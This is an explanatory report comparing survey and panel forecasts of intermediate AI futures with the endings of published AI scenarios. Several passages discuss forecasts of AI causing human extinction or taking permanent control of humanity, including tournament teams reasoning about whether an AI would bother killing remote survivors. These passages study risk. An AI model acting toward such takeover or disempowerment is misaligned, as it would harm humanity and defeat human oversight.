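# Intermediate AI outcomes: the probability forecasters give them and how often published scenarios depict them

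## What is an intermediate AI outcome, and what is being compared?

An intermediate AI outcome is a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) does not lead to human extinction, permanent human disempowerment, or radical and lasting flourishing. Those three are extreme outcomes. An intermediate outcome may still be clearly good, clearly bad or little different from the present. For more than a decade, researchers have asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely they think these outcomes are, and the respondents have given intermediate outcomes a large share of the probability. Over the same period, other writers have published detailed stories of how AI might develop, and the most widely read stories tend to end in an extreme outcome.

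Nobody seems to have published a census of how AI stories end, so comparing the stories with the probabilities requires an open count with a stated rule for sorting the endings. The comparison must also account for a probability and a story being different kinds of thing.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability of a stated outcome, by a stated date or under a stated condition. Anyone can check a long run of forecasts against events. The outcomes that a good forecaster calls 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten.

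Forecasts about AI come from surveys, standing panels and public platforms where anyone may enter a probability and revise it later. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people who have forecast unusually well in the past).

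A scenario describes a course of future events and need not carry a probability. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) searched decades of writing on scenario planning for phrases such as "a scenario is" and counted the words in the 77 definitions they kept. "Possible" appeared 26 times and "plausible" 19 times, but "probable" was not among the 26 most common terms. They define a scenario as a plausible story about the future that belongs to a set of meaningfully different stories. Their library leaned towards one school of planning that emphasises plausibility, so the count probably understates how often other schools consider probabilities.

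Most scenario work follows that school, though. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), the American tradition that began with the strategist Herman Kahn assigned likelihoods to outcomes, while planners at the oil company Shell deliberately avoided them and asked only that a scenario be plausible. A US government report from around 2003 found that some 85 percent of the scenario studies it surveyed used methods derived from Shell's. Shell still warns readers that its scenarios are not expectations of what will happen, "or even what will probably happen". In climate science, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) likewise defines scenarios as alternative images of the future with no likelihoods attached.

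In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) trace the split between scenario planners and forecasters to a disagreement about what anyone can know. Scenario planners think there are too many possible futures for probabilities to mean much, while forecasters think they can estimate the probabilities anyway. Tetlock and Scoblic want to combine the two approaches.

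Some published AI scenarios are purely scenarios, while others are also partly forecasts. *Advanced AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, ranging from a new slump in AI to an explosive acceleration. The think tank chose them partly for their diversity, so that policy-makers could test plans against all of them. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), tells a single storyline with two alternative endings. They call it their best guess and say they aim for predictive accuracy, which makes it partly a forecast. However, it is not their middle estimate, and co-author Scott Alexander suggests in *Introducing AI 2027* reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* argues that a scenario meant to predict should follow the rules of probability in a way that fiction need not.

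This report compares the share of probability that forecasters give to intermediate outcomes (the intermediate share) with the share of published scenarios that end in one. It compares classes of ending rather than exact storylines, because any story told in that much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. The share of scenarios measures what writers choose to depict, which may or may not follow what they believe, so it can't be read as a probability. If one scenario in a set of five ends in catastrophe, that doesn't mean its writers put the risk at 20 percent.

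### Value, size and speed

People use "intermediate", "medium" and "middle ground" to describe three separate properties of an AI future: how good or bad the result is, how large the impact is, and how fast the change comes. Much of the apparent disagreement about intermediate outcomes comes from mixing up these properties.

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) classifies futures by how much AI changes the world. A future is "low" if new AI has little effect, "medium" if AI changes a great deal but stops short of superintelligence (AI far beyond any human), and "high" if superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. Utopia and extinction are both "high" because the categories measure only the size of the change. The statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, also ranks social impact, whether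 or not that impact is welcome.

Their story shows how AI can transform the world and still lead to an outcome of only intermediate value. By 2035 humanoid robots do nearly any job, a third of Americans are still nominally employed, the state pays everyone an income, and medicine advances three times as fast as in the mid-2020s. But the birth rate is close to 0.1 children per woman, power is as concentrated as in the worst periods of history, and most people spend their days on a network of AI-made entertainment. No AI has taken over, but nobody would call this world a paradise.

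The same confusion can also happen in reverse. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal advocates, argues that the only two plausible futures are that AI progress slows down or that superintelligence makes the world radically strange. It rejects a middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming carries on. This claim is about how much the world will change, so someone could accept it and still expect the strange world to be a mixed blessing.

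Speed is separate from both size and value, since a slow transition could end in extinction and a sudden one in something ordinary. Grace and colleagues asked one question about whether AI might make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and another about how good or bad the long-run result would be. Other forecasters have combined these properties. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its expert panel, describes a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days, and a "slow" one in which AI remains a useful assistant without transformative impact. Those descriptions combine speed with size and include almost nothing about value, so answers about them cannot show how much probability forecasters give to outcomes of intermediate value.

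### Four kinds of ending

The comparison needs one code that works on forecasts and scenarios alike. It sorts the state of the world at a scenario's last date into four classes:

1. Extinction or permanent disempowerment.
2. Radical flourishing.
3. Large change, for good or ill, in which human civilisation recognisably continues.
4. Little change.

Large change and little change are the intermediate endings. Each scenario is coded by its last date because the earlier chapters of almost any scenario are intermediate. In *AI 2027*, for example, by late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, and ten thousand people march in Washington, so coding by chapter would classify much of the story as large change. The drawback of using the last date is that a scenario that stops early is coded as intermediate even if its writer expects disaster soon afterwards. *A Medium Scenario* counts as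 large change in 2035, although a country whose birth rate stayed at 0.1 would eventually lose nearly all its people.

AI Impacts asks respondents to divide 100 percent among five answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) lists the same options with scores from +2 to −2: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Finding the intermediate share requires the probabilities given to each answer, not just the average score, because a respondent who splits her probability evenly between the two extremes averages zero, as does one who is certain of a neutral result.

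The best-known classification of AI futures is *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak (2023). In the first world, AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI ends up rather like nuclear power, with a real effect but most of its promise unfulfilled. The other four worlds are divided by whether civilisation recognisably continues. If it does, AI systems remain tools and bring a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, which either turns out well on the whole (Futurama) or leads to mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite (AI-Dystopia). If it does not, AIs become something like a new species, and they either treat humans as benevolent gods would and provide unlimited abundance (Singularia) or wipe humans out from hostility or indifference (Paperclipalypse).

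| Code | AI Impacts answer | Aaronson and Barak's world |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Extremely bad | Paperclipalypse |
| 2. Radical flourishing | Extremely good | Singularia |
| 3. Large change | On balance good; more or less neutral; on balance bad | Futurama; AI-Dystopia |
| 4. Little change | No direct counterpart | AI-Fizzle |

The survey column fits worst in the bottom row. Respondents must assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), which rules out a fizzle. The "more or less neutral" outcome can't represent a fizzle either, because it could include enormous gains and losses that cancel out.

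The labels at the extremes are also loose. "Extremely good" includes rapid growth in human flourishing, which is milder than radical and lasting flourishing, so someone who expects a second industrial revolution could reasonably choose it. Some of the probability given to that answer therefore probably belongs under large change, in which case the three middle answers understate the intermediate share. "Extremely bad" could likewise cover disasters that humanity survives. But Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the medians were close to those for "extremely bad", which suggests that most respondents had something that severe in mind. Relabelling the answers would not remove the difference in time span between the survey, which concerns the long run, and a scenario, which stops on a particular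 date.

Aaronson and Barak's worlds fit the code better, partly because the code uses their test of whether civilisation recognisably continues. AI-Fizzle is the loosest match. *AI-Fizzle*, a glossary entry on the LessWrong forum, defines it as any effect smaller than the industrial or computer revolution, but an effect just short of the computer revolution would hardly count as little change. Singularia is also awkward to place, because its people live in abundance but the AIs are in charge, which read literally is permanent disempowerment. It goes under radical flourishing because the survey wording refers to disempowerment as severe as extinction, and a happy life under benevolent AIs does not obviously qualify. People who value human self-government for its own sake will have a reasonable objection to this.

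None of Aaronson and Barak's worlds describes humans surviving as powerless subjects of indifferent machines, which the code groups with extinction, or a utopia run by humans. AI-Dystopia could also become a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, since its rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse orders. The code counts this as large change if the tyrants are human, because humanity has not lost control, though many writers on existential risk would call it a catastrophe.

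"Five Worlds of AI" concentrates on extreme cases, assigns no probabilities, and allows for a real future that mixes several worlds or moves from one to another. It also notes that the same future might look like Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, which is a good reason for putting both under one code. A reader of the post thought it lacked a world that changes fast and dramatically in a blend of good and bad that people would never agree on. That world belongs in the large change class. The label fits badly if human civilisation is no longer recognisable, but the world is still intermediate by definition.

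### The probability left over after catastrophe

Public discussion of AI risk often turns on a single number, the probability of doom. It is tempting to subtract it from 100 percent and call the rest the chance of a middling future. But the rest contains utopia too:

intermediate share = 100% − P(extinction or permanent disempowerment) − P(radical flourishing)

Subtracting only catastrophe can give a much larger intermediate share than counting only the middle answers. The survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), conducted in 2012 and 2013, offered nearly the same five answers and called the worst one "existential catastrophe". On average, respondents gave 24 percent to "extremely good" and 58 percent to the three middle answers together, which leaves 18 percent for catastrophe. Subtracting only catastrophe would have put the intermediate share at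 82 percent. With Aaronson and Barak's worlds, the same method would count Singularia as intermediate. Singularia had 18 percent in one snapshot of *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus.

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* rejects a view common among people who worry about AI, that either humanity fails to give a powerful AI the right goals and everyone dies, or it succeeds and the result is roughly utopia. Someone who holds this view and puts doom at 10 percent gives intermediate outcomes a probability near zero, while someone else with the same 10 percent might give them 85 percent. The probability left over after catastrophe is therefore only an upper limit on the probability of intermediate outcomes. If the forecast covers only extinction, even that limit is too high, because the remainder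 includes worlds where people survive without any control over their future.

Survey answers that assume HLMI arrives need an adjustment in the opposite direction. Suppose a respondent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that HLMI ever arrives, and gives intermediate outcomes 60 percent if it does. If every future without HLMI is intermediate, the overall share is 0.8 × 60% + 20%, or 68 percent. That figure may be too high, since weaker AI might still help someone build a devastating weapon. But as long as catastrophe or utopia is less likely without HLMI than with it, the share conditional on HLMI understates the overall share.

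## How much probability do AI researchers and expert panels give to intermediate outcomes?

AI researchers give intermediate outcomes about two thirds of the probability, on average, when they assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Other groups of experts have mostly answered questions about how much and how quickly AI will change the world. Their answers are harder to convert into a probability of intermediate outcomes, but are consistent with a high one.

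### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, 2,704 researchers divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity. A year earlier, 559 researchers answered the same question.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2022 mean | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
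| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Three middle answers together | 61% | 68% | not the sum of the medians |

In 2023, researchers gave intermediate outcomes, broadly defined, a 68 percent probability, made up of 47 percent for outcomes that are good or bad on balance and 21 percent for "more or less neutral". The broad figure is the right one to compare with published scenarios. A strict figure, counting only "more or less neutral", measures how likely researchers thought AI was to leave humanity about as well off as before. The 68 percent is not evidence that researchers expect AI not to matter much, because most of it went to outcomes that are good or bad on balance.

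Another part of the survey gives some idea of what "on balance bad" might involve. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven AI-related problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures were 79 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 73 percent for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71 percent for worsening economic inequality. Respondents could rate a problem as concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so the ratings aren't forecasts. But most of the problems near the top of the list could harm a society for a long time without destroying it.

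The intermediate share rose by about seven points between 2022 and 2023, with most of that probability moving from "extremely bad". The proportion of respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, which could have produced a shift, but respondents from the original two venues held similar opinions to the rest. The averages moved away from the extremes but the medians did not, so the change probably came from people who had given the extremes a great deal of probability, which makes it weak evidence of a trend. There was a clearer change between 2016 and 2022, when the median for "extremely good" halved from 20 to 10 percent while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5 percent.

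No later results seem to be out. In January 2026, the newest items about the survey on the AI Impacts blog were a December 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 answers and an October 2025 Q&A about the survey's methods. The best direct evidence on the value of AI's long-run effects therefore dates from 2023.

### Why the medians do not add up

The medians in the last column add up to only 75 percent, even though every respondent's answers added up to 100. This happens because a median doesn't depend on how far the highest answer is above the middle one. In a hypothetical survey, three people divide their probability among an extremely good result, a middling one and an extremely bad one. The first answers 70, 30 and 0, the second 10, 85 and 5, and the third 5, 55 and 40. The averages are about 28, 57 and 15, which add up to 100, but the medians are 10, 55 and 5, which add up to 70.

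In the survey, the mean probability is higher than the median for all five answers, and the difference is proportionally largest at the extremes. The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice its median. So the typical respondent thought this outcome fairly unlikely, while a minority gave it a lot of probability.

The published medians are not enough to calculate the total probability that the typical respondent gives to the three intermediate outcomes. Adding the three middle medians gives 60 percent, and subtracting the two end medians from 100 gives 85 percent, but neither figure measures that total. Calculating it requires adding each respondent's three middle answers and then taking the median of those sums, which anyone can do with the anonymised answers AI Impacts has released.

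### How firm is the 68 percent?

The layout of the question probably raised the figure. Three of the five answers are intermediate, so a respondent with no opinion who split their probability evenly across all five would put 60 percent on intermediate outcomes. The average was 68 percent, only eight points higher.

Some evidence suggests that the layout affects the answers. The survey's direct questions about extinction and disempowerment offered no other outcomes to share the probability among. Grace and colleagues report average answers between 14 and 19 percent for these questions, depending on the wording, compared with 9 percent for "extremely bad". The direct answers should have been lower, because the questions cover a narrower range of outcomes and don't include the assumption that HLMI exists. If they replaced the 9 percent, the intermediate share would be between 58 and 63 percent.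 That is still a majority, so the main finding holds, but the 68 percent figure is only approximate.

Respondents may also have had quite different worlds in mind. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI), and others when machines would be able to do every occupation, in both cases better and more cheaply than humans. The combined forecasts gave the first milestone an even chance of arriving by 2047 and the second by 2116, although the two sound nearly identical. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. If researchers differ that much over what full automation involves, they were probably not all judging the same thing when they rated its effects.

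The low response rate probably did not bias the results much. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15 percent, after offering each person 50 dollars. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk. Grace and colleagues then compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and women were 66 percent as likely. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, so having fewer of them lowers the intermediate share. People in industry gave a slightly higher median to "extremely good" (about 13 percent, against 10 percent in academia), so having fewer of them raises it. Neither effect can be large, because women made up only about a tenth of the people contacted and the industry medians were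 otherwise close to the academic ones.

Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have dominated the sample, but it also means that many of the answers were fairly quick guesses. It is unclear whether more thought would have changed them, because two tables in the 2024 preprint cannot both be correct. In one, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. In the other, the median answer from what appears to be the same group is 5 percent.

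Of respondents who had spent twenty years or more in their field, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly.

Two other surveys of similar people gave broadly similar results. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues, using the same five answers, produced medians of 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 percent from best to worst. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". About two thirds chose one of the milder answers, with just over half somewhat optimistic and 15 percent somewhat pessimistic. Another 20 percent were extremely optimistic and 2 percent extremely pessimistic.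 The poll is only loosely comparable, because a professor can be extremely optimistic about a fairly ordinary future.

### Moderate individuals or a divided profession?

An average of 68 percent could come from researchers who are each unsure what will happen, or from opposing camps whose members are each certain. The three invented groups below each have ten members and the same averages: 20 percent for an extremely good result, 70 percent for a middling one and 10 percent for an extremely bad one.

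| Group | What the members answer (extremely good, middle, extremely bad) |
|---|---|
| Moderate | All ten answer 20, 70, 10 |
| Certain | Seven answer 0, 100, 0; two answer 100, 0, 0; one answers 0, 0, 100 |
| Mixed | Five answer 0, 100, 0; five answer 40, 40, 20 |

The two groups have the same averages, although everyone in the first takes extinction seriously and only one person in the second does, and that person considers no other outcome.

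However, the 68 percent reflects probability that individual researchers put on the middle answers, because an average cannot be above zero if everyone answers zero. If half of a group were certain of utopia and the other half certain of extinction, the averages would be 50 percent for utopia, 0 for the middle answers and 50 for extinction.

The averages also limit how many respondents can hold an all-or-nothing view. Respondents gave the two extremes an average of 32 percent combined, so at most 32 percent of them can have given the extremes all of their probability, and at most 40 percent can have given them 80 percent or more. At least 60 percent of researchers must therefore have given intermediate outcomes more than 20 percent of their probability, and the true share is surely higher.

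The individual answers show that most respondents were unsure themselves, rather than divided into camps that were each certain of one outcome. Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these respondents still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good ones at least a 5 percent chance.

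But some were much more unsure than others. Grace and colleagues charted the five answers from each of 800 randomly chosen respondents, and these ranged from almost complete optimism to almost complete pessimism. About one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a 25 percent chance or more. On the most widely asked of the direct questions about extinction, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16 percent, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. So the profession most resembles the "mixed" group, but with less distinct divisions. The average is a reasonable summary of its opinion if every researcher's answer counts equally, but the typical researcher doesn't hold that average view.

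### Large changes and fast changes

The researchers who gave 68 percent to intermediate outcomes still expected HLMI to change the world substantially. AI Impacts asked roughly 300 of them how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically after HLMI, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty years. Another group of nearly the same size gave a median of 60 percent to machines becoming vastly better than humans at every profession within thirty years of HLMI. Most of these researchers evidently think the world can change more than it has at any time in recent history without the outcome being extremely good or extremely bad.

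This matters for interpreting the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has produced the most detailed recent forecasts but asked mainly about size and speed. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and surveys it every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts seem to take some care over their answers. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

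In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can review the research literature as well as a capable doctoral student and handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The average expert gave slow progress a 28 percent chance and rapid progress 23 percent, leaving 49 percent for moderate progress.

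The institute first published these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, and readers objected that they were not. Panellists had forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

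Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 10 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17 percent, which is well above her own probability. A second panellist may be sure that progress will be moderate and that 17 percent of the panel will wrongly choose "rapid". He would also forecast 17 percent, even though he puts the probability of rapid progress at zero.

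The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report and the post. The corrected version describes the 23 percent as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the design because they will be able to score forecasts of the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answers don't show what the experts themselves believed in 2025. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question and given his own probabilities, and others may have done the same. The published numbers are therefore probably a mix of expected vote shares and personal probabilities, in unknown proportions.

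In a separate study published in 2026, economists put 39 percent on slow progress, 47 percent on moderate progress and 14 percent on rapid progress. Under rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected the US economy to grow by around 4 percent a year and labour force participation to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs. These changes would be large, but the country would still have a recognisable economy and labour market, so even the 14 percent for rapid progress can't be read as a probability of extreme outcomes.

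### The Technological Richter Scale

LEAP's question about the Technological Richter Scale is easier to interpret. Panellists estimate how likely AI's impact by 2040 is to fall at each level of the scale. Credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10.

In spring 2026 the experts gave an average of 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 percent. Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, with the experts' figure for level 8 or above rising from 63 to 70 percent.

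The institute also followed the same 264 experts and superforecasters through both waves. The average level the experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely result grew from 38 to 53 percent. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15 percent raised it by more than a level and 11 percent lowered it by more than a level.

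These answers give a rough lower limit on the probability of intermediate outcomes. Human extinction and lasting utopia would presumably both count as level 10, since either would be at least as momentous as the rise of humans. If so, the experts gave extreme outcomes at most an 11 percent chance by 2040, and intermediate ones at least 89 percent. If some panellists put some extreme outcomes at level 9, the lower limit falls to 65 percent. Both limits apply to 2040, whereas the AI Impacts question was about the long run, and a world that is still intermediate in 2040 could still reach an extreme outcome later.

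The institute separately asked panellists whether they expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive or negative. Some 58 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42 percent of the public. These are shares of people, not probabilities, and the published figures combine "somewhat" with "very", so they don't distinguish those who expect a modest improvement from those who expect radical flourishing. Answers to more specific questions were mixed, which fits an intermediate future fairly well. About 73 percent of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, and 68 percent expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

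### What the panel expects from rapid progress

Two Forecasting Research Institute waves from the summer of 2026 come closer to measuring value. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers harms, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits. In both waves, panellists made separate forecasts for a world with slow AI progress up to 2030 and one with rapid progress, which shows how they think speed would affect outcomes. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

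| Forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US losses to cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

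The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports expert forecasts in which rapid AI progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by five, though the median expert still gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding one this century. With no assumption about the speed of progress, the experts put the risk at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

These figures are not probabilities of an extreme outcome. They are too high in one respect, because they include disasters that kill a tenth of humanity but leave survivors who might rebuild, which would make the outcome intermediate by definition. They also leave out futures where AI takes permanent control without killing many people, which makes them too low. The published answers don't show which error is larger.

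The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance of another intermediate outcome, in which two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040.

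The expected benefits also fall far short of utopia. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more. Developing economies gain much less. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were around 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances. No median in any scenario was above 6.1. Some panellists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved the world average, so life satisfaction may be a poor measure of how well humanity is doing. Still, the panel expects even the fast scenario to bring ten or more extra years of life and much faster growth but little change in life satisfaction, which is fairly described as an intermediate outcome.

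The main reason to doubt these forecasts is the forecasters' recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. LEAP has already had this problem. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs this test, reported a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

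If the panel underestimates the pace of AI, it gives too little weight to rapid progress, but correcting that error alone would not make the intermediate share small. Someone certain of rapid progress who otherwise accepted the panel's median forecasts would still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent, and would still expect the benefits to be large and unevenly spread. The intermediate share would be small only if the panel were also wrong about what rapid progress would lead to. It might be. The rapid scenario describes AI in 2030 that can match or surpass the best humans, and a forecaster who has not thought hard about what such systems would do over the following seventy years may just be extending familiar trends.

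### People closer to the scenario writers

People who work on AI safety, including many writers of AI scenarios, tend to be more worried than AI researchers in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one such group, mostly people early in their AI careers who had volunteered forecasts about the coming year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that HLMI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, only 38 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

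Epoch AI considers this combination of views fairly common among people who work on AI safety. But their probability of doom, like anyone's, sets only an upper limit on the probability they give to intermediate outcomes. Two people who both put extinction at 15 percent may disagree completely about the other 85 percent, and they would probably write very different scenarios.

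## What do forecasting tournaments and platforms show?

Forecasters in the largest tournament on existential risk thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction this century, but the organisers didn't ask them what they expected instead. A smaller follow-up project did ask, and sceptics of AI risk put most of their probability on intermediate outcomes, while people worried about AI put most of theirs on the two extremes. Participants on public forecasting platforms give intermediate outcomes between half and two thirds of the probability, but they have almost no incentive to be accurate.

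### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, forecast threats to humanity that included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages they refined their individual forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

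| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

There were only about 30 AI experts. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Although superforecasters' probabilities were low, both they and experts gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

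These forecasts limit the probability of an intermediate outcome only very loosely, to at most 99.6 percent for the median superforecaster and 97 percent for the median AI expert. The tournament had no matching question about flourishing that would lower these limits.

Any probability given to permanent AI control without extinction would lower these limits further. Some tournament teams argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. That is a good reason to doubt extinction, but it doesn't affect whether AI could take over. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the follow-up project thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. If that ratio held for the median AI expert, the upper limit would fall from 97 to 85 percent.

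The tournament also needed a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. He recommended also scoring people on how well they predict each other's judgements. The institute used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

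The people who did best at this were less worried than the rest. The median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts. Better forecasters may see less risk, but that top fifth of AI experts was just five people, and superforecasters beat the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's views.

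*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. People who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when events are less likely to embarrass them.

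### What each side expects instead of extinction

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptical (nine superforecasters and two experts). The other eleven were experts concerned about it, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

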